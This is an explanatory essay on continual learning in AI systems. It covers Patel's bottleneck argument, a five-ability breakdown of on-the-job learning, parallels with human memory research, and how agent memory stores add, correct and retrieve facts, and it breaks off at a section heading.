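# Continual learning in AI: five separate abilities and the bottleneck claim

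## What is continual learning, and why is its absence called a bottleneck?

Continual learning is lasting change in what a system knows or does that comes from experience after the system has gone into use. People routinely learn this way at work. A new accounts clerk is slow and makes mistakes in the first month, but by the end of the year knows the suppliers, the software and the manager's habits. Most AI products are built on large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, and by default these do not improve with use. A firm that has used one for a year has either the model it started with or a newer version that the developer trained elsewhere.

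Since 2025, some researchers and commentators have called this gap a bottleneck, meaning the main thing that keeps AI systems from doing whole jobs and so from transforming the economy. The claim is hard to judge as stated, because an AI system can store what it learns in several of its parts and because "continual learning" covers abilities that have little in common.

### How a language model is built and used

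A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the network works through enormous amounts of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). The training software measures the error and moves every weight a small step in the direction that would have reduced it. If θ stands for all the weights, L for the error and η for the size of the step, each update is

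θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ), the gradient, lists how the error responds to each weight.

Later training stages adjust the weights in the same way, using different material. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as answers that experts wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer then releases the model and, in most products, keeps its weights frozen. As a result, "deployed models do not learn from user interaction," according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

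A frozen model can still respond to new information through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's request, the conversation so far and any accompanying documents. This material can immediately improve performance. For example, a model given a few worked examples will often handle the next case correctly. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. Researchers demonstrated it across a broad range of tasks in 2020.

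The model runs inside a harness, the software that builds the context, runs tools and keeps files. In a coding product, for instance, the harness copies the relevant files into the context, runs the program the model writes and returns the error messages. Many harnesses also perform retrieval, which means searching a store of documents and copying the best matches into the context. Retrieval can supply facts missing from the training data, again without changing the weights.

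Unless something was saved, a new session with a language model starts with the same weights and an empty context window. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of someone who wrote a paper with a model and wants help with the follow-up. They must put the first paper back into the context if the system hasn't written notes for itself.

### One rule for every kind of update

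A benchmark paper, the CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), contains a compact formula that covers all of these cases:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here n counts learning updates. θₙ is the model's weights at step n, and sₙ is the saved state, meaning everything the system retains outside the weights, such as memories and written procedures. The new experience, eₙ, may include records of what the system did, the results its tools returned, and any feedback or reward. Uₙ is the procedure that uses the new experience to turn the current weights and saved state into the next ones. One update can draw on many interactions.

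Suppose a manager tells an AI bookkeeping assistant that the tax rate has changed. If the harness writes the new rate to a file, s changes and θ does not. This is the frozen-model case, in which the rule reduces to Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). If the developer instead trains the model on the manager's message, θ changes. If neither happens, s and θ stay the same, and the message has no effect on the assistant's work the next day.

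A lasting change can live in five places, and they differ in reach and in cost.

- The weights act on every session without anyone having to look anything up. Updating them often, or differently for each customer, is expensive and technically difficult.
- The context window acts at once, but only for as long as the session lasts. It is also a bulky way to hold information. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), works the figures for one model, Llama 3 70B: about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in context, against 0.075 bits of weights for each token of training text. The ratio is about 35 million to one.
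- A memory store holds notes, records or past episodes outside the model. A note there has no effect until the harness brings it back into the context.
- The harness itself can change, for example so that the system always checks the totals before it sends a report.
- Tools can accumulate, as when an agent writes a small program for matching invoices to payments and keeps it for next time.

*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), groups memory, skill libraries and interaction protocols as parts of the harness, since all of them lie outside the weights. It also distinguishes learning from searching longer or sampling more answers to one question. These methods can look like learning and may improve the result, but they usually leave the system unchanged.

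Saving information does not prove learning either. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that saved state can keep a piece of work going from one day to the next without making the agent more capable. For example, an assistant that reopens yesterday's half-finished spreadsheet can continue the work, but it takes a series of attempts over time to find out whether it will do the next spreadsheet better.

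### The older meaning: many tasks, no forgetting

Machine-learning researchers used the term "continual learning" for a narrower problem long before language models. In 1989, research on networks that learned one thing after another showed that later updates to shared weights could overwrite earlier knowledge. This loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

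The training formula shows why forgetting happens. When a network that has learned task 1 trains on task 2, the error L measures performance on task 2 alone, so each step changes the weights to improve task 2, even if that damages task 1. Ordinary training avoids this by mixing the material from all tasks together, but a learner that meets its tasks in sequence, as a person does, has no such mixture.

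Hou and colleagues define the classical problem formally. Tasks T₁ to T_K arrive in order, each with its own data and error measure. At step k, the learner can update its weights on the current data, with little or no access to the old data, but should keep the total expected error low over all tasks up to k. The network has to be plastic enough to learn the new task and stable enough to retain the old ones, and these requirements conflict. Researchers have developed many remedies, from replaying old examples to penalising changes in the weights that earlier tasks rely on.

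According to the same survey, classical work assumed that a system learns in a training stage before release, stores what it learns in its weights, and learns through gradient updates on data collected beforehand. The sense of the term that has spread since 2025 drops all three assumptions. Learning may happen during use, and the result may be stored in a text file that the agent itself writes. Researchers used to test whether a network could still do task 1 after learning task 2. People who now use the term usually want to know whether the system does its job better in its sixth month than in its first week.

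Forgetting is still a concern in the newer sense of continual learning, but only for systems whose weights change. A frozen model cannot forget catastrophically because nothing overwrites its weights. It also cannot gain anything except through the input its harness provides, and the bottleneck argument starts from this limitation.

### Patel's argument

On 2 June 2025 Patel published *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel has described AGI (artificial general intelligence) as the ability to completely automate something like 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The essay is informal, but its reasoning can be divided into steps.

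1. Large companies have not rebuilt their work around LLMs, and stodgy management is not the reason. It is "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs." Patel's evidence is his own: probably more than a hundred hours spent building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and co-write essays, tasks at which he rated the models 5 out of 10.
2. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
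3. LLMs do not get better over time in this way. A user cannot give one high-level feedback. He can rework the system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of the context), and this produces nothing close to the improvement of a human employee.
4. Written instructions cannot stand in for practice. Imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one, who must then play Charlie Parker cold. However good the notes become, no child learns the instrument like this.
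5. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning does not fill the gap, because someone must build a special training environment for each small part of the job. Patel's human editors needed none. They noticed things themselves and thought about what the audience liked.
6. Models do learn within a session. After Patel has rewritten a few bad paragraphs, the suggestions for the next one become good. But this understanding of his style is gone when the session ends.
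7. Summarising the session is a brittle fix. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo a hard-won optimisation after compressing its history, because the reason for it had not made it into the summary.
8. So AI systems may do many subtasks tolerably well, but they cannot work as actual employees until they can learn on the job.

The argument depends mainly on steps 2 and 3. The saxophone example, the remarks on fine-tuning and the complaint about summaries each rule out a workaround that a reader might propose. Step 1 is the weakest evidence, since it is based on one person's experience with mid-2025 models on a handful of editing tasks.

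Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. He was optimistic about the longer run. Copies of a model could pool what each had learned in a different job, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job at once, and he expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of the models once the problem was solved.

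According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel some months after the essay, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly more hopeful that August. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* raises a different doubt, acknowledging in a note that continual learning may be unnecessary for any particular goal. For example, a language model might learn a new field less efficiently than a mathematician does and still reach new results in it.

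### What changed in December 2025

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published on 2 December, Patel kept the diagnosis and changed much of what surrounded it.

Patel now drew evidence from the AI companies as well as from his own work. Developers were paying a supply chain of firms to build training environments in which models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. One obvious reply is that teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than having every copy learn it again for every customer. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but answered that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company or context. His example was a biologist at a dinner he attended, whose work includes looking at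 slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only resembles one. An AI researcher at the dinner called this a textbook problem that would be easy to train for. Patel's point was that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

His forecast also became more gradual. In June he had already expected a broken early version to come first. By December he was comparing progress on continual learning to that on in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 and which researchers are still improving. He expected some company to release a feature it called continual learning in 2026, and human-level ability to take another 5 to 10 years. He no longer expected whoever got there first to gain a runaway advantage, partly because rivals would copy the method and partly because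 returns would shrink. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, but the millionth might see little that the others had missed.

The most important change for the bottleneck claim is Patel's new prediction that by 2030 the companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but would not have automated all knowledge work. He expected other obstacles to have come to light by then. On this account, continual learning is necessary for automating whole jobs, but is probably one of several requirements. This is a weaker claim than a casual reader might take from the June essay.

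He has since faced the stronger objection that a model's weights would never need to change if employees become productive after about six months and a context window could hold six months of work. In his 2026 essay, Patel rejects this because a context that only grows does not scale and because people learn by compressing experience into general knowledge. In August, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he returned to the saxophone example and argued that AI systems cannot do whole jobs as competently as people if they can only write themselves notes between sessions.

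### Five abilities and one clerk

Patel's examples would need different fixes. Forgetting a style preference, forgetting the reason for a line of code and being unable to play an instrument have little in common except that something failed to last. The accounts clerk from the opening shows the differences more clearly, because the clerk does all of the following within a year in the same job.

Factual memory is the ability to store new facts and correct old ones, as when the tax rate changes in spring and the clerk learns the new one. Someone can state the new rate in a sentence and ask a question to check that the clerk knows it. Correcting a fact is harder than storing one, because the clerk must stop applying the old rate to new invoices but still apply it to invoices from before the change.

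The clerk also closes the books faster each month. This is skill acquisition, which means doing a kind of task better, faster or with fewer resources through practice. The skill can't be put into a sentence, and a clerk who could recite the whole procedure might still be slow. The evidence for it is improvement over repeated closings, though some of that improvement may have another cause, such as an easier month.

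After some months the clerk sees that one supplier's invoices are usually wrong. The clerk can't learn this from a single invoice, and has to compare many, notice the pattern and remember it in a form that guides later cases. Turning many separate experiences into lasting general lessons is called consolidation. The lesson must also have the right scope. The clerk should check this supplier's invoices more carefully, without assuming that all of them are wrong or becoming suspicious of other suppliers.

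Learning from sparse or delayed feedback means learning from signals of success that come rarely, or long after the actions that caused them. The clerk learns this way when a yearly audit shows which entries were mistakes. By then the clerk may have repeated a mistake many times without knowing it. The auditor may report that an entry from February is wrong without being able to say whether the clerk misread the invoice, chose the wrong account or followed bad advice. Working out which earlier action deserves the credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment.

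Lastly, the manager now wants shorter memos. Preference updating means learning what a particular person wants and noticing when it changes. Unlike the tax rate, the manager's preference isn't something the clerk can look up in an official source. The manager may never announce the change, and may only start skimming the memos or asking questions that the third page already answered. If the clerk goes by the memos the manager praised last year, the new ones will be too long.

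These abilities build on one another. The clerk learns facts from the audit, may draw a general lesson from several audits, and turns a lesson into a skill by applying it often enough. But a person or machine can also have one ability without another. For example, a clerk can remember rates very well and have no sense of what the manager wants.

Other researchers divide continual learning in a similar way. The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* are sequences of five work assignments linked by five forms of reusable knowledge. Its Tools and Skills category matches skill acquisition, and User Context matches preference updating. Strategy, the reuse of approaches that worked and of lessons about recurring pitfalls, is close to consolidation. Data Dependency (earlier information that later work needs) and Domain Knowledge (professional rules and conventions) fall mostly under factual memory.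 None of the five corresponds to the audit. The benchmark grades each assignment on submission and gives any diagnostic feedback right after a failed attempt.

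## How do psychologists divide human memory, and does the division fit AI?

The accounts clerk's five abilities come from asking what a job demands. Psychologists and neuroscientists divide human memory using other evidence, much of it from people who lost one kind of learning to brain injury or illness but kept another. Designers of AI agents have adopted the resulting terms, and many now describe agents as having "episodic" or "procedural" memory. These terms fit some parts of an AI system much better than others.

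### The standard division

Psychologists separate working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about now, from long-term memory. The review article *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015) divides long-term memory into two parts.

Declarative memory covers facts and events that a person can consciously recall. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished two forms of it. Episodic memory covers events from a particular time and place, such as the morning the manager announced the new tax rate. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the rate itself. The clerk may know the rate for years after forgetting the announcement.

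Nondeclarative memory covers several kinds of memory, including skills, habits, priming and simple conditioning. Priming is the improved ability to detect or produce something after a recent encounter with it. An example of simple conditioning is learning to blink at a tone that always comes before a puff of air. In each case experience changes what people do without their having to recall anything.

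The neuroscientist Larry Squire drew this division as a tree. *Multiple Memory Systems* (Fortin, 2018), a set of lecture slides, reproduces the tree with a brain region for each branch. Declarative memory depends on the medial temporal lobes, the inner parts of the temporal lobes that contain the hippocampus. Skills and habits depend on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and priming depends on the cortex. Conditioning depends on the amygdala for emotional responses and the cerebellum for muscular responses.

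Nondeclarative learning need not be physical. In *Structure and function of declarative and nondeclarative memory systems*, Squire and Zola (1996) include among its forms learning to sort items into categories and forming an idea of a category's typical member from examples. So people can learn some general lessons without being able to put them into words.

### What injuries reveal

The main evidence for the division comes from dissociations, in which an injury ruins performance on task A but leaves task B intact. The tasks may depend on different parts of the brain, or A may be harder and so suffer first from any damage. A double dissociation largely rules out the second explanation, because another patient or group of patients with a different injury shows the opposite pattern, with B ruined and A intact.

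The best-known case is H.M., a man whose surgeon removed part of both medial temporal lobes in 1953 to relieve severe epilepsy. His seizures became much rarer, but he lost most of his ability to form lasting memories of events. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) describes his condition 14 years after the operation. His IQ was 104 shortly before surgery and 118 in 1962, but he scored 64 on a memory scale where 100 is average. After six months of weekday work at a rehabilitation centre, he could not describe the place or the job.

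Yet H.M. could learn some things. Brenda Milner asked him to draw a line between the two outlines of a star while he could see the star, his hand and the pencil only in a mirror. Over three days he became faster and made fewer errors, although he remembered nothing of the earlier sessions. He still had the skill when tested nearly a year later.

H.M. did far worse on a maze with 28 choice points, where he had to remember the right sequence of turns. People of similar age and intelligence mastered it in fewer than 25 trials, but he showed no improvement in 215. On another maze, which he could feel but not see, he traced the path faster with practice but made as many errors after 80 trials as at the start, so he improved at the movement without learning the route.

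Milner and colleagues also reported a double dissociation. K.M., a patient who had lost the front part of both frontal lobes, saw 12 photographs of faces and 90 seconds later picked them out of 25 with one mistake. H.M. and two other patients with medial temporal damage did badly. But on a card-sorting test in which the correct rule keeps changing, K.M. continued to use rules that had stopped working, while the three amnesic patients rarely did. The researchers thought H.M.'s amnesia probably helped him on this test, because he quickly forgot the old rule.

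Other results in the same paper are less clear-cut. When the researchers shortened the visual maze to a path H.M. could hold in mind, he learned it after 155 trials and still benefited from the practice six days later, but it did not help him with a slightly longer version. He also made 48% fewer errors in recognising incomplete drawings an hour after his first attempt, though all ten control subjects improved more. Milner and colleagues suggested that the controls did better because they could remember the objects' names. A healthy person may use conscious memory on a task that an amnesic patient has to do without it, so equal practice does not guarantee that both are doing the same task.

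### Predicting the weather

Mirror drawing is a physical skill, so it leaves open whether the spared ability extends to other kinds of learning. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, tested learning that involves no physical skill. Their participants predicted which of two outcomes would follow a combination of cues that made one outcome more likely but not certain.

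The usual version is the weather prediction task, described in *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* A participant sees one, two or three of four tarot cards, in any of 14 combinations, and predicts rain or sunshine. One card goes with rain on 75% of its trials, and another goes with sunshine on 75%. Each of the other two goes with one outcome on only 57% of its trials. Memorising individual trials helps little, because the same cards can precede rain on one trial and sunshine on the next. The participant has to learn the odds gradually from feedback after each guess.

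An earlier study by Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, found that amnesic patients improved from 50% correct, which is chance, to about 65%, at the same rate as healthy people. The 1996 study added patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the neostriatum (the caudate nucleus and putamen, the main part of the striatum). The Parkinson's patients failed to learn the predictions but remembered the training session well, while the amnesic patients learned normally but remembered the session very poorly. Knowlton and colleagues concluded that damage in the two groups affected separate systems that work in parallel, one for gradual learning of associations and one for conscious memory.

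The separation is less complete over longer practice. *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* reports that healthy people began to outperform the amnesic patients after about 50 trials, so conscious memory appears to help eventually.

### A few seconds' delay

Foerde and Shohamy (2011), in *Feedback Timing Modulates Brain Systems for Learning in Humans*, found that a small change in timing can move a task from one memory system to another, which suggests that a task does not belong to one system by its nature. They compared learning from immediate feedback, given after about one second, with learning from feedback delayed by about seven seconds. Patients with Parkinson's disease did worse than healthy people when the feedback was immediate, but not when it was delayed.

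The researchers also scanned the brains of healthy people. Learning from immediate feedback was associated with activity in the striatum, and learning from delayed feedback with activity in the hippocampus. Participants afterward had better episodic memory for the events with delayed feedback. A later experiment found the opposite pattern to the first patient group in amnesic patients, who had trouble with delayed feedback but not with immediate feedback. Together, the results from the two patient groups form a double dissociation in which the timing of the feedback varies.

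Smith, Boomer and colleagues (2014) found a similar result with a different method in *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*. They withheld feedback until the end of each block of trials. People could still learn categories that followed a rule they could state, but not categories they would normally learn by feel.

Researchers have not settled exactly what the delay does. The 2026 paper *Action or Stimulus* accepts that the delay changes how much each brain region contributes, and examines whether it also matters if people are learning about their own actions or about something they saw. The delays in these experiments are also much shorter than the clerk's wait for the yearly audit. Still, they give a reason to treat learning from delayed feedback as a separate ability, because the brain seems to use different mechanisms when feedback is delayed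 by only a few seconds.

### Separate systems or kinds of processing?

A dissociation shows that two tasks do not depend on all the same things, but this alone does not show that they use separate memory systems. In the late 1980s, Henry Roediger and other psychologists argued against drawing that conclusion. They proposed that memory tests differ in the processing they require. Completing a word from its first letters draws on how the word looks, while recalling a list draws on what the words mean. People do best when a test calls for the same processing they used when they studied. For example, people who read a word can identify it more often when it is flashed very briefly than people who worked it out from its opposite, but those who worked it out remember better that it was on the list. A single memory system could produce both results because the two tests require different processing.

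The reply relies on evidence from amnesia. If the problem were in processing meaning, amnesic patients should fail every test that depends on meaning. But H.M. showed normal priming when he had to name members of a category, which depends on meaning. When researchers told him to remember words from similar material, he did badly on every test. It is hard to explain with the processing account why an injury would impair conscious remembering but still let a person use a memory without it.

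Some of the evidence for separate memory systems has also weakened. Researchers long treated the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, as a test of nondeclarative learning, until H.M. and another severely amnesic patient proved unable to learn it. *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems* notes growing doubt that people learn the weather task mainly through a nondeclarative system. *Asking the right questions* reports that people who do well when cues only partly predict the answer also tend to do well when cues determine it, which suggests shared mechanisms. *Revisiting the Role of the Medial Temporal Lobe in Motor Learning* (McDougle, Wilterson and colleagues, 2022) also re-examined the assumption that conscious memory contributes nothing to motor skill.

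*Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness* (Bayley, Frascino and Squire, 2005) best answers these doubts. Habits are hard to study in healthy people, who tend to turn everything they learn into conscious knowledge. The researchers therefore worked with two patients who had large medial temporal lesions and no functioning declarative memory. Over many weeks of trial and error, both learned which object in each of several pairs was the correct choice, though neither could describe the task at the start of a session. Their knowledge was rigid, and their performance collapsed when the researchers changed the test format.

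Psychologists define nondeclarative memory as memory that lacks conscious awareness or does not depend on the medial temporal lobe, but this does not explain how it works. As a compromise, Reber (2013) proposes that it is a general capacity of the brain's processing networks to improve with use, rather than one more system. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. The split between conscious recall and the rest is well supported, but the divisions within nondeclarative memory are much less certain. Ordinary tasks usually draw on both kinds of memory, and every job does.

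### How the terms reached AI

A language agent is a system in which an LLM chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. By 2023 research groups were building many such agents and describing them in incompatible terms. Sumers, Yao and colleagues proposed a common framework, CoALA, in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). It draws on cognitive architectures, which are earlier AI programs designed to imitate human thought. One of these, Soar, already had working, procedural, semantic and episodic memories.

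CoALA gives a language agent the same four:

- Working memory holds the current goals, recent observations and anything the agent has just retrieved. The harness builds the model's context from part of it.
- Episodic memory holds records of earlier experience, such as a log of a past attempt at a task.
- Semantic memory holds knowledge about the world and the agent itself. After failing at a household task, for instance, an agent might store the fact that the kitchen has no dishwasher.
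- Procedural memory holds the agent's know-how. Part of it is implicit, in the weights, and part is explicit, in the agent's code.

Under CoALA, an agent learns whenever it writes to one of its long-term memories. In the notation of *Continual Learning Exam*, fine-tuning changes θ, and every other such write changes the saved state s. Sumers and colleagues found that researchers had mostly studied how agents add to memory, and rarely how they change or delete its contents.

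The framework has been influential, and *MAPLE* (2026), a design for personalised agents, traces its categories back to Tulving. But the categories can differ less than their names suggest. In CoALA, agents represent information as text by default. A past event, a fact and a written procedure may therefore all be paragraphs that the harness stores, searches and copies into the context in the same way, with only a label to tell them apart.

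*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the consequence with two items about LoRA, a low-compute method of fine-tuning. One is the claim that LoRA achieves 95% of the quality of full fine-tuning, and the other is a record that the user corrected the agent about LoRA yesterday. The claim should stay until better evidence replaces it, while the record should fade unless it becomes part of a lasting pattern. CoALA classifies both as long-term memory and has no separate rules for updating or forgetting them.

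*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, makes a similar criticism. Older architectures such as Soar separated their memories in operation as well as in name. Today's LLM agents use the same names, but nothing prevents a lesson about procedure from silently overwriting a stored fact. The survey therefore lists six questions to ask about each stored item, including who or what it applies to, where it came from and whether the agent may revise it. For the bookkeeping assistant, answering these is more useful than deciding whether a tax rate is "semantic".

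### Is a frozen model like an amnesic patient?

Writers often compare language models to people with amnesia, and the comparison is partly accurate. A frozen model has broad knowledge from before its release and a working memory for the current session, but no lasting record of new events. H.M. had much the same combination after 1953.

The comparison with H.M. does not hold for skills. He got better at mirror drawing without remembering that he had practised, whereas a frozen model with no saved notes lacks both declarative and nondeclarative learning after release.

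Adding notes restores something like declarative memory, but a skill file (a written procedure or piece of code that an agent saves and reuses) is an odd sort of procedural memory. The model has to read written instructions each time it uses them, as a beginner would with a manual. Code runs without that step, so it is closer to a habit, and it can be just as rigid. For example, a program for matching invoices may fail when a supplier changes the layout. Training the weights is the nearest equivalent to human practice, since it improves performance without producing a statement of what changed. This is also why Reber's description of gradual improvement within processing networks suits neural networks better than a chart of separate memory stores.

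### Dividing by test scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The list is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how people's results on many tests correlate.

The list scores general knowledge, working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval separately. Storage is the ability to keep learning new information, and retrieval is the ability to recall stored knowledge fluently and without making things up. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for storage. The paper describes large context windows and search tools as ways of covering up this gap.

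Separating storage from knowledge is useful because a model can know a great deal and still be unable to add to it. But a score of zero for storage gives little indication of which kind of learning is missing. The category combines associations, the gist of stories or conversations, and word-for-word recall, and it groups remembering a user's preferences with remembering a procedure. It does not measure whether a worker improves over months of practice or can learn from an audit, so an AI system could raise its score considerably by remembering more and still make the same mistakes.

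### Matching the five abilities to human memory

Of the five abilities, only factual memory and skill acquisition clearly correspond to types of memory in the psychologists' division. Consolidation is a process that links some of those types. Complementary learning systems theory, for example, holds that the hippocampus records episodes quickly while the cortex slowly extracts what they have in common.

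Preference updating fits this division worst. Squire's tree includes shifts in judgement and preference, but these are changes in what the learner likes. A person who knows that their manager now wants shorter memos knows something about someone else, and may hold it as a fact, a set of remembered incidents or a habit of writing briefly. Ding and colleagues list preferences as a separate type of agent memory, alongside episodes, facts and skills, which makes practical sense for a system that serves many people.

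| Ability | Nearest human system | Where an AI system could store it | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual memory | Semantic memory, with episodic memory for how the person learned the fact | Memory store or weights | A note can survive word for word and still have no effect if the harness fails to retrieve it. |
| Skill acquisition | Skills and habits, which depend on the striatum | Skill files, tools, the harness or weights | People improve through practice itself. A frozen model improves only if something saves a change, and it must reread written instructions each time. |
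| Consolidation | Transfer from episodic to semantic memory, and some unconscious learning of categories | Summaries and general rules in a memory store, or weights | The brain does this without instructions. In an agent, a designer or the model must decide when to generalise, and a summary may replace the records behind it. |
| Learning from sparse or delayed feedback | The striatum for immediate feedback and the hippocampus for delays of a few seconds | Logs of past actions in a memory store, or weights trained on the eventual result | The human experiments cover seconds. Keeping a complete log for a year does not reveal which action caused the result. |
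| Preference updating | No system of its own; it draws on facts, episodes and habits | A user profile in a memory store, or weights adjusted for one user | The human division sorts what a learner retains, without regard to whose wishes it concerns. An AI system must also keep many users' preferences apart. |

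## Can AI systems store new facts and correct old ones?

Factual memory involves three different jobs. Suppose a country raises its standard tax rate from 20% to 22% on 1 April. A bookkeeping assistant that has never stored a rate for that country only has to add a fact. One that has stored 20% has to replace it, while keeping the old rate for invoices dated before April. It then has to work out that the price list, the invoice template and the money set aside for the quarterly tax payment must also change, even if the announcement mentions none of them.

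How well a system does each job depends heavily on where it puts the new rate.

### Putting the fact in the context

The quickest way to give a model a new fact is to tell it. If the manager types that the rate is 22% from 1 April, the model can use the new rate at once, even if its frozen weights would otherwise lead it to answer 20%.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether models given a new fact also update the facts that depend on it. If Lionel Messi changes teams, for example, his league and country of residence may change too. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains thousands of such changes, each with questions about related facts that should change or stay the same. When the researchers stated the new fact in the prompt, GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% across three sets of changes. On questions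 that required a logical inference, it scored only 31% and 33% on two of the sets, partly because it often declined to answer. Current models are much stronger than GPT-3.

The model can return to the old rate as soon as the manager's message leaves the context, because it then has only its weights to rely on.

### Saving the fact as a note

A memory store keeps the message for later sessions, but someone has to decide what happens to the existing note that gives 20%.

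According to *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026), current systems differ mainly in how they store new facts and correct old ones. Mem0 uses one language-model call to pick out new facts and another to compare each with similar stored facts, then add, update or delete entries. Updating discards the old value, such as a past tax rate that an assistant still needs for a late invoice from March. Other systems keep everything, so contradictory notes pile up. Zep keeps the old entry and marks when it stopped being valid, which suits the tax rate best but takes many more model calls. Zhu and Wu cite a measurement by the makers of Mem0, a rival product, that Zep used over 600,000 tokens to process one long test conversation.

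Replacement can also fail because the system doesn't recognise that two notes concern the same thing. In *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark for outdated entries in agent memory, the model GLM-4.6 compared each incoming fact with its five nearest neighbours in the store and decided what to rewrite or delete. Answers based on the resulting memory were 98.0% correct when incoming facts used full names, but 81.3% when they used short forms. With short forms, the search often missed the older entry, so the model didn't replace it. If the stored note refers to "the standard rate of value added tax" and the manager writes "VAT goes to 22", the assistant may keep both notes.

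### Finding the note again

Most systems retrieve a stored note by splitting documents into passages, then scoring each passage's relevance to the question in one or both of two ways.

The first compares meanings. A separate neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding q and the passage's embedding d:

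score(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The second compares words. A common formula, BM25, raises a passage's score for each word it shares with the question. Rare words add more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages have their scores reduced somewhat for their length.

Many systems combine the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. Each passage scores 1/(60 + its rank) in each ranking, and the harness copies the passages with the highest total scores into the context.

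This procedure can easily favour the old rate. Suppose the question is "What is our standard tax rate?" and the store holds "Our standard tax rate is 20%" and "From 1 April VAT goes up to 22%". The embedding search might rank the new note first and the old one second. The word search would probably rank the old note first, because it repeats the question's words, and might rank the new one third. The old note then scores 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325, and the new one scores 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.0323. Neither ranking depends on which note is still true. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) makes the general argument and rejects better similarity rules as a solution to outdated facts.

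A system that retrieves both notes can still answer incorrectly. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, attribute many errors to the last step, in which the model has to discard irrelevant passages, resolve conflicts, set aside what it learned in training and write the answer all at once.

### When a stored fact reverses

An agent with outdated notes can do worse than one with no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that learns which software tool works for each kind of task. Each run had 160 tasks in four phases. The tools that worked stayed the same in the first phase, changed slightly in the second, reversed in the third, and changed back in the fourth. The agent could discover the reversal only by failing.

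During the reversal, an agent with append-only memory, which keeps every note active, succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. The notes had helped before the reversal, but now they did harm. They still matched the task perfectly, so the agent kept retrieving them and choosing the tool that used to work. Zhou and colleagues express the condition for harm as ξη > b, where ξ is the chance of retrieving an outdated note, η is the chance of following it, and b is the benefit from notes that are still correct.

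Letting the newest value win did not help, and that agent also scored 21.0%. It saved a tool only after a success, so the old note survived until the agent happened to succeed with something else. The researchers' own system, TEPA, scored 95.0%. It counts how often experience has supported a note (s) and contradicted it (f), and estimates the note's reliability as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA archives a note and stops retrieving it when q falls below 0.3 or when the note's recent success rate falls below 0.34. The second condition matters for notes with a long record, because after ten successes a note would need 25 failures before q fell below 0.3.

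The simulation contained no language model, so the cause is clear, but the result doesn't show how often real agents would behave this way. The program also gave the memory correct labels for which notes concerned the same subject. When the researchers corrupted 20% of those labels, TEPA's score fell to 77.7%.

The equivalent for the bookkeeping assistant is an unannounced rate change, after which the tax office starts rejecting invoices. An official table of rates would avoid the problem if the assistant checked it every time. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes a test of this arrangement with a calendar tool that gives the correct meeting room and a stored note that gives the wrong one. Since the tool supplies the answer, the note can only be redundant or harmful.

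### Editing one fact into the weights

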